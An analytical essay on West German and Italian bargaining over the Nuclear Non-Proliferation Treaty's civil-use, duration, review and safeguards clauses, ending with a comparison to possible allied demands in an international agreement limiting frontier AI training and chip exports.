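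Italy's request for automatic reviews failed, as did a Nigerian proposal that review conferences decide by majority vote. Under Article VIII, paragraph 3, the parties had to meet in Geneva after five years to review the treaty "with a view to assuring that the purposes of the Preamble and the provisions" were being realised. After that, a majority of the parties could obtain further conferences at five-year intervals. The review covered the preamble, as Bonn had wanted, but a conference has no power to change the treaty, punish a violation or let a party leave.

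### What the reviews have delivered

The parties have held a review conference about every five years, and in 1995 they agreed to continue the practice. Bonn therefore got the automatic reviews it wanted through a political decision. The rules allow votes, but the conferences customarily adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block adoption.

| Conference | Agreed result | Main obstacle to agreement |
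|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration | |
| 1980 | None | Disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1985 | Final declaration | |
| 1990 | None | A test ban |
| 1995 | Extension package, but no agreed review | Disarmament |
| 2000 | Final document with 13 steps towards disarmament | |
| 2005 | None | Priorities, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | 64-point action plan | |
| 2015 | None | A zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East |
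| 2022 | None | Russian objections to wording on the occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine |
| 2026 | None | Iran |

Even the successful review conferences could not enforce what they agreed. One of the 13 steps agreed in 2000 was to preserve the treaty limiting American and Russian missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Reviews can still put useful pressure on governments. West Germany, which had sold Brazil a complete fuel cycle in 1975, announced at the 1990 conference that it would make new nuclear exports only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

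In 1967 Italy wanted the first review conference to offer a way to withdraw from the treaty. At the eleventh, which opened in New York on 27 April 2026, Italian Ambassador Leonardo Bencini told the delegates that there was "no alternative to the NPT" (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, *The Review Conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

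The 11th NPT Review Conference ended in late May without a final document, the third in a row to end without one. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and argues that reviews cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, pointed to the actions of Israel and the United States in an interview with the newspaper Kommersant. He said that sharp and sometimes irreconcilable differences had appeared in the first weeks, which suggests that the disagreement went beyond the wording on Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, also finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

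The Russian foreign ministry said that the lack of a document was not a tragedy, RIA Novosti reported in June. It had no legal effect, since the treaty continues whether or not a review succeeds. But three failures in a row weaken Washington's 1967 argument for reviews, because a government whose complaints go unanswered has less reason to wait for the next conference.

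## What the two campaigns changed, and what was left to declarations

West Germany and Italy raised most of the disputed civil nuclear issues before there was a complete draft, but other governments were asking for many of the same things. To judge what the two allies achieved, one has to compare the dates of requests and drafts, and ask whom the negotiators wanted to satisfy when they changed the wording.

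### How the two allies reached the drafters

Bonn worked mainly through private talks in Washington, and its first success there came from a misunderstanding. On 18 January 1967 Foster told Ambassador Knappstein that the wording was still provisional, though changes would be difficult. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Knappstein apparently reported home that the Americans would "definitely not" consider German proposals, and Kiesinger became very angry. Washington immediately denied ruling out German proposals and told all its NATO allies that it had not agreed to the text and that they could suggest changes.

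Public anger also helped. In late February Ambassador McGhee reported from Bonn that influential Germans' fears of American "abandonment" had reached "disturbing proportions". After studying the message, Rusk decided to send Foster to Bonn. Three weeks after that visit the Americans circulated a draft with several changes that the Germans had wanted. But countries like West Germany and Italy never bargained as equal partners, although a counsellor at the German embassy argued that they should and complained that consultation was not negotiation. Foster worried that he might end up with a treaty that suited only West Germany.

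In the North Atlantic Council the Americans asked only that the allies not object. On 20 April 1967 Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary-general, summed up that most allies welcomed the draft, two had substantive reservations, and none wished to stop the United States from submitting it on its own responsibility. This procedure suited Washington, and it also suited Bonn and Rome, which could let the treaty go forward without endorsing it. But to stop the treaty, they would have had to object openly. In June Brandt told the Americans that Bonn did not want to be the only stumbling block.

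Italy's seat in Geneva gave it limited influence at first. In February 1967 the Italian delegate, Francesco Cavalletti, repeated his government's reservations at a private meeting of the four Western delegations. Foster warned that stating some of them in public might kill the treaty. Britain and Canada then pressed the Italian government hard in Rome, and the Italians agreed to keep quiet. They did not submit a formal amendment until 24 October.

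Washington also planned to have third countries raise some of the German points. Fisher told an Italian diplomat that a paragraph on nuclear blackmail would come better from a non-aligned country than from a member of a nuclear alliance. Ambassador Grewe told the NATO council on 4 April that West Germany could not rely on others to look after its interests, and he was right about the blackmail clause. Nigeria and Egypt took up the subject in the committee that autumn, but neither proposed what Bonn had asked for. Nigeria wanted the nuclear powers to defend any non-nuclear state under nuclear threat, and Egypt proposed the Soviet ban on use, which would not have covered West Germany.

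West Germany dealt with other governments besides Washington. A chronology in the National Security Archive records that on 27 January von Staden said Bonn was consulting other non-nuclear powers. American officials soon became convinced by Japan's questions that the Germans had been in close touch with Tokyo. In March Fanfani assured Foster that Italy had not coordinated its position with anyone, although many of the Italian questions were identical to the German ones. A request from one of these governments may therefore have started with another.

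### Who else wanted the same changes

The table lists the earliest clearly dated West German or Italian requests alongside those of other governments. It omits requests that had no effect on the treaty text.

| Change | Bonn or Rome | Other governments | Draft that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article on peaceful use | West Germany, 4 April 1967 | Mexico, March 1967; Soviet Union, 20 May | August 1967 |
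| Research on automatic inspection | West Germany, March 1967 | | August 1967 |
| A low price for peaceful explosions | West Germany, February 1967 | Mexico asks for an article on the service, 19 September | August 1967 (preamble), January 1968 (article) |
| Joint safeguards agreements with the IAEA | | Belgium, June 1967 | January 1968 |
| Protection from unwanted amendments | West Germany, 8 March 1967 | Britain, April; Romania, 19 October | August 1967 and January 1968 |
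| A decision on duration after 25 years | West Germany, 8 March 1967; Italy, August | Japan, 28 December 1966; Switzerland, November 1967 | January 1968 |
| Reviews every five years | West Germany, 4 April 1967 | Japan, 28 December 1966; Romania, 19 October 1967; Sweden, 8 February 1968 | March 1968 |

West Germany's strongest claim to have influenced the treaty concerns the method of inspection. In March 1967 Schnippenkoetter suggested to Foster that inspectors should follow only the flow of nuclear material through a plant. The American draft of 31 March applied safeguards to material and added a paragraph on automation, which Stoltenberg had asked about. In July Roshchin objected that the Americans had covered material but not facilities. The wording survived, and in April 1968 the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that only materials would really be subject to inspection. Limiting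 inspection to material addressed the fear of industrial espionage more directly than a right to refuse particular inspectors, because inspectors who track material have less reason to study a plant's equipment.

Bonn deserves less credit for the clause that allowed Euratom to go on inspecting. In June 1967 Albert Willot, the Belgian observer in Geneva, suggested that countries make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or in association with other States". A few days later the Germans asked Washington to keep its own article and accept no alternative without consulting them. When Belgium tried to arrange a Euratom meeting about the problem, the Germans said they were not interested unless France took part. France refused, and the Belgians gave up.

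The five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on common principles in Luxembourg on 27 October. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they did not all share the German objections to the same degree, but the article of January 1968 drew partly on their principles. German and Italian resistance had made a compromise necessary, and Belgium supplied the idea for it.

Japan objected to unlimited duration before West Germany did, but American officials designed their duration clause mainly to satisfy the Germans and Italians. West Germany and Italy can therefore claim more credit than Japan for the 25-year conference, even though neither got the terms it wanted.

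Japan has a much stronger claim to credit for regular reviews. In January 1967 Schnippenkoetter objected to a review conference because East Germany might attend. McGhee recommended that Washington drop the conference, make it optional or hold separate conferences in three capitals. Bonn had changed its mind by April, but Foster took the Japanese proposal to the Soviets.

Mexico did the most to turn general statements into duties, and according to ACDA the co-chairmen gave its amendments particularly close attention. Britain proposed giving members of the IAEA board a veto over later changes to the treaty, partly to keep such changes from coming into force against Bonn's wishes.

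The clearest effect of the two campaigns was to delay the treaty. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs thought that the superpowers could have presented one in February 1967, and blamed consultations with NATO allies for the delay until August. Moscow also caused some of the delay by withholding its approval of the June draft for weeks during the Middle Eastern crisis. In those six months the drafters added the article on peaceful use, the clause on automation, the wording on price and the board members' veto. After August the other committee members had a text to amend, so German and Italian influence is harder to separate from theirs.

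### What the demands were for

The State Department's intelligence bureau gave the most hostile explanation of German conduct. On 8 April 1967 it suspected that Bonn wanted to kill the treaty without taking the blame. The bureau's director, Thomas Hughes (1967), wrote in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that he thought this would best explain recent German behaviour.

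The behaviour did look suspicious. Four days earlier Grewe had raised reservations in the NATO council about almost every part of the treaty. Some Americans thought he was exceeding his instructions, but Schnippenkoetter told them that Chancellor Kiesinger was shocked by the accusation, because Grewe had said exactly what Kiesinger thought. On 7 April the defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, said that the treaty should be the keystone of a European settlement that included German reunification, a condition that no amendment in Geneva could have met.

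There was also an older reason for distrust. In 1964 the United States had sounded out its allies about making separate declarations that they would not acquire nuclear weapons, but dropped the idea because West Germany and Italy objected. Schröder, then foreign minister, said West Germany could make such a commitment only once NATO had a jointly owned nuclear force. Worries about reactors or fuel cannot explain that refusal, because the declarations would have concerned weapons.

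Five weeks earlier, however, Hughes's own bureau had taken a different view. In *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes (1967) reported that the cabinet was understood to have agreed in January not to oppose the treaty, and that this had spurred the treaty's opponents on. A summary in the Wilson Center's archive adds that Hughes expected Bonn to sign eventually. That report fits the later evidence better. It describes a government whose members had different aims, whereas the April note is an attempt to find a single policy behind their actions. Brandt needed concessions that would make the treaty defensible in the Bundestag, while Schröder and Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, could use the same demands to delay it.

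West Germany's next actions are also evidence against deliberate sabotage. Under the American safeguards article of 31 March, the IAEA's own safeguards would apply if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree within three years. Euratom officials called this provision a "guillotine", and it gave opponents of the treaty an excellent argument. West Germany nevertheless drafted a milder replacement, which the United States and the other Euratom countries accepted. It also dropped its most obstructive demand, that the treaty should enter into force only with everyone's agreement.

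This does not completely refute Hughes. A government that wanted to wreck the treaty without being blamed would also have cooperated whenever it risked standing alone, as Bonn did in June. But an explanation that fits both obstruction and cooperation is of limited use, and there is much stronger evidence for the industrial concern, including West Germany's spending on reactors and similar complaints from Canada and the Benelux countries.

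Italy's motives were also mixed. Prime Minister Aldo Moro feared that the treaty would give France a unique position in Europe and help de Gaulle keep Britain out of the European Community. Some of the demands were meant for critics at home. In February 1967 Fanfani said he must do nothing that would let later governments and the next generation claim that Italy had been sold out. He also reported severe criticism in the Supreme Defence Council and considerable opposition in parliament. In March an Italian delegate in Geneva told the Americans that, apart from safeguards, Italy's problems were more about presentation than substance.

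West Germany's delay in signing shows what mattered most to Kiesinger's side of the coalition. In July 1968, with the text complete, Gerhard Jahn, a state secretary in the foreign office, told reporters that before signing, Bonn wanted the firmest possible assurances that NATO would continue in its present form (*Nuclear Treaty*, in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, 1968). Jahn expected Italy and the Benelux countries to sign soon. The following April, Hughes (1969), in *FRG*, a note on the continuing delay, found the old objections unchanged. He thought some politicians were using them "to rationalize an opposition that is really based on nationalistic emotions". Seven months later, Brandt's new government signed the same text.

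Historians disagree about how far nuclear weapons ambitions explain the two countries' demands. Kuentzel (2014) is the most suspicious. *Bonn und die Bombe*, first published in 1992, treats the effort to limit inspections as part of a struggle between nuclear ambition and renunciation. Andreas Lutsch argues that Bonn cared above all about American protection and a voice in NATO's nuclear planning, and that its signature did not permanently settle the German nuclear question. Leopoldo Nuti, who has written the fullest history of Italy's nuclear policy, emphasises Italy's status. Rome had used nuclear cooperation in NATO to keep up with larger allies, and the treaty threatened to give Italy a permanently lower rank.

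Roland Popp looks more at the negotiations as a whole, and describes a superpower deal that became a wider compromise as other governments bargained over it. French diplomats in 1968 would have agreed only in part, because they thought the Geneva committee had played a modest role. They did note, however, that Italy and Romania had broken with their blocs and joined the non-aligned countries in leading the debate.

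Sorting the demands by use makes these readings easier to reconcile. Fuel for exported reactors and limits on what inspectors could see were useful to a reactor industry whether or not anyone wanted a bomb. A right to withdraw immediately under nuclear threat had no commercial value, and a five-year term had mainly strategic uses. The treaty and the accompanying American assurances gave Bonn much of what it wanted for its industry and almost none of what it wanted for strategic reasons. Kuentzel's reading explains the demands that failed better than those that succeeded, which a government with no interest in weapons would also have made.

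### Italy tries again at the non-nuclear conference

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but Italy regarded the bargaining as unfinished. In 1966 the General Assembly had decided to hold a conference of countries without nuclear weapons. It opened in Geneva on 29 August 1968, eight days after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. West Germany could take part in its own name, and Brandt addressed the conference.

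In *Conference of Non-Nuclear Countries* (1968), a memorandum of 20 September, the Italian foreign ministry (MAE) said it wanted the conference to promote further agreements on how to apply the treaty, so as to "diminish and correct" its harmful consequences for non-nuclear countries. Rome had failed to get several protections into the treaty's text and was now seeking them in the arrangements for implementing it.

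Italy asked for free access to nuclear fuel and equipment, which goes further than the "fullest possible exchange" in Article IV. The ministry argued that free access was the spirit of the treaty and that many signatory governments had confirmed this in statements. It also revived Fanfani's plan for the nuclear powers to hand over fissile material, now for the benefit of developing countries.

For peaceful nuclear explosions the Italians wanted an entirely new organisation. MAE gave four reasons for not using the IAEA:

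- The nuclear powers practically controlled the agency.
- It would already have the heavy task of inspection.
- Too many functions would make it too powerful.
- Its members were not necessarily parties to the treaty, and France had a permanent seat on its board.

The last reason was the strongest, because a country that had refused to join could have helped run a service meant for members. If the conference rejected a separate organisation, Italy was prepared to consider an autonomous body inside the agency.

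Italy had one small success over inspections. A group of African and Asian countries had proposed an agenda item on inspecting industrial plants in non-nuclear states, and the Italians persuaded the conference to replace it with one on preventing the diversion of nuclear material. They were defending the limit Schnippenkoetter had suggested to Foster the year before. The ministry found German and Swiss proposals on the subject interesting.

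The most ambitious idea was to make the conference permanent. Italy submitted a draft resolution for further meetings every few years, with a small committee working between them. The Italian foreign ministry (MAE) thought that such a body could guide the IAEA without duplicating it. This would have given countries without nuclear weapons a forum that the superpowers did not chair. On security and disarmament, the Italians mostly listened, preferring to leave those subjects to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, where Italy had a seat and most other conference participants did not.

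The conference ended on 28 September without creating a permanent body. It asked the General Assembly to consider how to continue the work, but a second conference never met. The review conferences, in which nuclear powers take part, became the main place to argue about how governments were carrying out the treaty.

### The declarations of 1969 and 1975

Both governments recorded the rest of their case in declarations. Italy made one when it signed in January 1969 and confirmed it on ratification. West Germany issued a note and a statement when it signed that November, then summarised them in six points in May 1975.

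In an interpretative declaration, a government tells other countries how it reads a treaty. The declaration does not change the government's obligations or force others to accept its reading. A court or another party may take it into account when the treaty's wording is unclear. It carries more weight if other parties agree with it, and if all of them do, the reading can become an agreed interpretation. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a statement meant to have the effect of a reservation counts as one, whatever the government calls it.

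In guidelines of 2011, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, said that a country which agrees to a treaty only on condition that a particular reading applies must follow the rules for reservations. The West German declaration of 1975 comes close to setting such a condition, though how close depends on the language in which it is read. In the texts printed by the United Nations, Bonn sets out the *Voraussetzungen* (preconditions) on which it joins, which the French version gives as "conditions". The British government's translation says "understanding". The six points are mostly expectations and readings of the treaty, so "understanding" is probably the fairer word.

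| Subject | West Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | The treaty must not prejudice nuclear research, development, use or cooperation, or put German industry at a disadvantage | Research must remain free, and a peaceful explosive different from a weapon would be allowed |
| Supply | In 1969, existing supply contracts should continue while Euratom and the IAEA negotiated; no separate point in 1975 | In 1969, the same position on Euratom's supply arrangements |
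| Duration | No claim to a limited term | No claim to a limited term |
| Withdrawal | No new right to leave, but German security must continue to rest on NATO | No new right to leave; the treaty is compatible with existing alliances |

The West Germans went into more detail on peaceful use. In their 1969 statement, they declared that nobody could refuse nuclear trade merely by alleging that a buyer might use what it bought for weapons. They wanted to counter the kind of Soviet accusation that Bonn had feared since the talks began. German diplomats could cite the statement in an argument, but it bound Moscow no more than the American interpretations did.

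The point about supply was no longer urgent by 1975 because Euratom and the IAEA had reached their agreement. A general claim to fuel would have had little effect in any case. West Germany could declare that the treaty did not prevent American deliveries, but its declaration could not oblige the United States to make them. For deliveries, it still depended on contracts and on promises such as Rusk's letter.

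The limits of a declaration are even clearer on duration. Article X sets out who decides on the treaty's future and when. A government that declared itself bound for only 15 years would have been changing the article, and other parties could have objected to that as a reservation. Italy therefore could not use a declaration to continue its fight over duration, which was its longest over the text.

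A declaration had some practical use on withdrawal, because the clause already lets each country judge for itself whether an emergency justifies leaving. In 1969 Bonn said that it assumed its security would rest on NATO "or an equivalent security system". The shorter 1975 version mentioned only NATO. In both versions, West Germany gave the other parties notice that it might leave the treaty if the alliance ended.

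In August 1975 the United States answered Italy's remark about explosives. It repeated its view that any foreseeable nuclear explosive could serve as a weapon, and said that the treaty banned them all without qualification. It also pointed out that Italy had attached no declaration to the ratification it deposited in Washington, although Rome had stated its views separately in identical words. The United States considered Italy "bound by all the terms of the Treaty without exception", and the United Nations published this reply with the other documents.

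## Would US allies ask for the same protections in an AI agreement?

West Germany and Italy could bargain over a draft written by the superpowers, but US allies have no such text for AI. The proposals for an international limit have come from researchers, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, described efforts towards an agreement as still in their very early stages. When Washington restricted AI chips and models in 2025 and 2026, the European Commission asked it to treat partners fairly, but did not ask for protections in a treaty. Any account of what allies would demand in a real negotiation therefore relies on inference from the researchers' drafts, reactions like the Commission's and the nuclear precedent.

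### What the draft agreements would allow

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft takes several clauses from the NPT, including the one on withdrawal.

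The draft mainly limits training. Companies train an AI model by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips, and that number is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and leave those below 10^22 unrestricted. For a run between the two limits, a company would have to disclose its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

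Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already above the upper limit in mid-2025. Companies could keep using these models but retrain them only lightly. A technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

The rules on chips would affect ordinary business more. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared and monitored building. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling the machines that make the chips would require approval from both Washington and Beijing, even between coalition members. Countries outside the coalition could expect to be refused both chips and machines. The draft gives no party a right to use a model that someone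 else has trained.

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. Amendments would take effect once the council's members agreed, without ratification by anyone else. The other parties could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. The agreement would have no end date, but a party could leave on 12 months' notice in an emergency. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it then worked towards superintelligence, other parties could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

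A related version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has a 15-member council that decides by vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and all parties would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Britain and France would therefore have permanent seats, while Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to stand for election.

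Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI. It would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

| Subject | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted civil use | All peaceful uses except nuclear explosives | Training up to 10^24 operations, with approval above 10^22; exemptions for safe uses | Training below an agreed limit |
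| Access to technology | "Fullest possible exchange" | Chip sales normally approved; chipmaking machines need American and Chinese consent | Not covered |
| Duration | A decision by majority after 25 years | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Amendment | A majority with several vetoes; binds those that ratify | Agreement within the council | Parties agree later on conditions for raising the limit |
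| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | 12 months | Four months |

Other researchers have concentrated on what countries would receive. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers efforts to widen international access to AI's benefits. In a summary of the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis explain that this could be done by sharing resources, access or profits. Much of this work is about poorer countries, whose position is closer to Mexico's in 1967 than to West Germany's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared technology more generally, as an incentive for any state not at the forefront of AI.

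In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, that would deny the best chips to countries outside it. He also proposes an American-led project in which allies would develop advanced AI together. Members might use the resulting model over the internet, or receive its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it themselves.

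### How allies have reacted to American controls

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could buy them almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were barred from buying them. Most other countries, including 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, faced limits on how many they could buy.

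The seven allies named above had little to complain about for themselves. The European Commission objected on behalf of the rest, and two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a statement that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, in the middle group, also protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so the foreign complaints were not the only pressure to withdraw it.

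That August, in a joint statement on trade with the United States, the European Union said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to prevent the technology from leaking. The arrangement closely resembled the 1960s bargain over reactor fuel. Like Rusk's letters to Bonn and Rome, it was a political undertaking that a later government could drop.

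The next dispute was over access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it on national security grounds to stop giving foreigners access, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟评估美国AI出口管制，要求不歧视伙伴* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Reuters. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) described an "Americans-only order" that had locked Europeans out.

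The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that such models posed serious cybersecurity risks, but said emergency measures against those risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Virkkunen repeated that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports. She called for cooperation on powerful models and for quick steps to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

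Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, so the interruption was much shorter than the halt in American nuclear exports to the European Community in 1978. But a reactor already loaded with fuel could keep running through an embargo of a few months, while European users of the two models lost access immediately. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the American arrangements as a licensing system in practice, although the underlying executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

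These statements show that the Commission resents unequal treatment and wants secure access. They are weaker evidence about individual governments, because the Commission does not speak for Britain, Japan or South Korea, and Germany or Italy might take a different position in a security negotiation.

An earlier episode is better evidence about Germany and Italy. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI law, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the makers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising company to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The final law kept binding rules, with extra duties for the makers of the largest models. The three governments were resisting European regulation rather than a superpower treaty, but they were willing to delay a law about AI risks to protect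 industries that were still small.

### Why allies might bargain, and why they might not

The case for expecting a repeat of 1967 depends on four premises:

- An agreement between the leading AI powers would restrict industry in countries that are behind.
- Allies have something that the leaders need.
- Allies are counting on civilian AI for economic growth.
- Inspectors can tell permitted AI from forbidden AI.

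MIRI's draft would certainly restrict countries that trail the leaders in AI. Mistral has already trained models above the proposed limit and would not be allowed to train larger ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the worry that a club of advanced states would deepen inequality between countries, which is also a criticism of the nuclear treaty.

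But a limit on computing power would also bind the leaders, and they would lose more from it. Unlike the NPT, the MIRI draft makes no exception for them, and it would stop OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Mistral. Scher and colleagues openly list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. An ally would therefore find it hard to claim that the agreement was aimed at its industry.

A limit that applies to everyone can still preserve an existing advantage. If an American company had trained a model with 10^26 operations before the agreement took effect, it could keep selling that model, while a European competitor could train with only 10^24, a hundredth as much. The agreement's starting date would divide companies much as the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 divided countries. The European company could build on models whose owners had published the weights, but it would have no right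 to use the American company's model.

Some allies have leverage because the supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of those chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. ASML's machines depend on optics from Zeiss in Germany. MIRI staff have argued that an agreement could work without worldwide adoption if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. If that is right, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter more to such an agreement than most countries.

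US allies would find it hard to use this kind of leverage against the country that protects them. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure and at some cost to the company. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country, using sanctions if necessary. West Germany could exploit the Soviet Union's fear of a German bomb in 1967, but China has no comparable fear of a German superintelligence. China would want the Netherlands in the agreement mainly to settle who could buy Dutch machines.

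Italy and Britain have no such bottleneck. Their signatures would matter mainly because companies could otherwise move data centres there to escape the limits. Finke worries most about a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. A rich ally with plenty of electricity and no treaty obligations would fit that description well.

The chip purchases, the campaign for technological independence and the dispute of 2023 are good evidence that governments, at least in Europe, expect AI to matter economically. But a country can profit from AI without building it, just as a factory can use nuclear electricity without owning a reactor company. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so a government that cared only about productivity might accept it readily. It would ask for reliable access and leave the right to develop models to others. That position is less attractive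 after the June interruption, which showed that access can end suddenly when it depends on another government's export policy.

A government might also fear superintelligence enough to give up some growth. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. An ally that believed this would have reason to limit its demands, because other countries could also use any exemption it won for its own companies. But this was also true of exemptions in the NPT, and West Germany still asked for them.

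The premise that permitted AI can be distinguished from forbidden AI is the weakest of the four. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its level of enrichment. A model built only to read medical scans is about as easy to classify, but a general-purpose model is harder because the same one may write software for a bank and help design a more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They would prefer to limit abilities, but they limit the number of computing operations instead because inspectors can count them.

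That number will soon be outdated because better methods reduce the operations needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed fall to a third each year. Their ban begins at 100 times the level at which supervision begins, so at that rate, a little over four years from now, a company could build a model as capable as one forbidden today without any supervision. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold gain each year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. The MIRI draft would also restrict research to slow this process, and that restriction would create a further dispute with universities and companies in allied countries.

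If the two kinds of AI cannot be separated, leaders may treat requests for general-purpose models as the superpowers treated requests for peaceful nuclear explosives, by offering the benefits but keeping the device. An AI company does something similar when it lets customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. Belfield's choice between access over the internet and a copy of the weights is also about who holds the model.

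### Which nuclear demands would carry over

A right to peaceful technology is the easiest demand to imagine. The preamble of the MIRI draft mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but the articles leave exemptions to the technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. In 1967 West Germany would not accept a peaceful-use provision that appeared only in the preamble. Allies would have good reason to ask for an article in an AI agreement too, such as one listing civil uses that the council could not ban.

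The leaders would have a stronger reason to refuse an open-ended right than they had in 1967. As methods improve, a training run that is harmless one year may be dangerous a few years later, whereas reactor fuel does not become more explosive. A sensible clause would therefore protect named uses, such as medical imaging or weather forecasting, and make the right depend on inspection, which Article IV of the NPT does not do.

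The old worry about spin-off would be more justified for AI, because research on advanced models can improve commercial products almost immediately. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously as one possible condition for lifting the limits. Finke points out that companies outside such a project would presumably remain restricted while it ran. Any country whose engineers took part would learn methods of great commercial value, so allies would probably insist on places in the project and a share of its results.

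Inspection would revive the fear of industrial espionage. Scher and colleagues want to let inspectors see all the code and data for a mid-sized training run, and to pass information about declared runs to the United States and China. Their safeguards include review at the company's own site and a ban on removing storage devices. A German company would still have to show its methods to officials from the two countries where its main competitors are based. American companies would face Chinese inspectors as well, so the burden would be more equal than under the NPT. Allies might ask for what West Germany obtained in 1967, a limit on inspection to what inspectors need. Here, that would be the number of operations and the purpose of the run.

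Of all the old demands, guaranteed supply is the one with the best evidence that allies would make it again. The Commission complained when Washington rationed chips and again when it cut off models, and the 2025 trade statement includes a European plan to buy US chips. In a treaty, allies could ask that controls treat all members alike, that suppliers give notice before cutting anyone off, and that a country in good standing lose access only for a stated reason. The MIRI draft meets part of this demand by presuming approval for chip sales between members.

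A chip also keeps working after an embargo begins. Scher and colleagues give AI chips a useful life of a few years, so a country that owned its data centres would have time to negotiate, while one that rented computing power or paid to use an American model would have none. Some allies might therefore value a guarantee of access to models more than a guarantee of chips, although it would be harder to write. A contract can specify a number of chips, but the best model one year may be out of date the next, and its owner may have a real security reason for withholding the replacement.

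Exporters would have concerns too, as West Germany did when it wanted to sell reactors without Soviet interference. Under the MIRI draft, China could veto the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to a South Korean factory, even if all three countries were members in good standing. This goes well beyond the NPT, which lets suppliers trade freely with any country that accepts safeguards. Scher and colleagues explain that a member might build up a chip industry and then leave, and the history of Iran's enrichment plants gives that worry some basis. But the Netherlands and South Korea would be giving two other governments control over some of their most valuable exports. I would be surprised if they accepted this without resistance, and they could reasonably ask for the presumption of approval that the draft already gives to chips.

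Peaceful nuclear explosions have no exact equivalent in AI, but the clause on their price might have one. Unlike those explosions, advanced AI models already have paying customers around the world. If an agreement froze development with a few American and Chinese companies in the lead, those companies would face little new competition and could raise their prices. An ally might therefore ask for a clause like Bonn's 1967 wording, to keep the cost of past research out of the charges. Companies that had spent billions on that research would resist much harder than the American government did over explosives it had already paid for.

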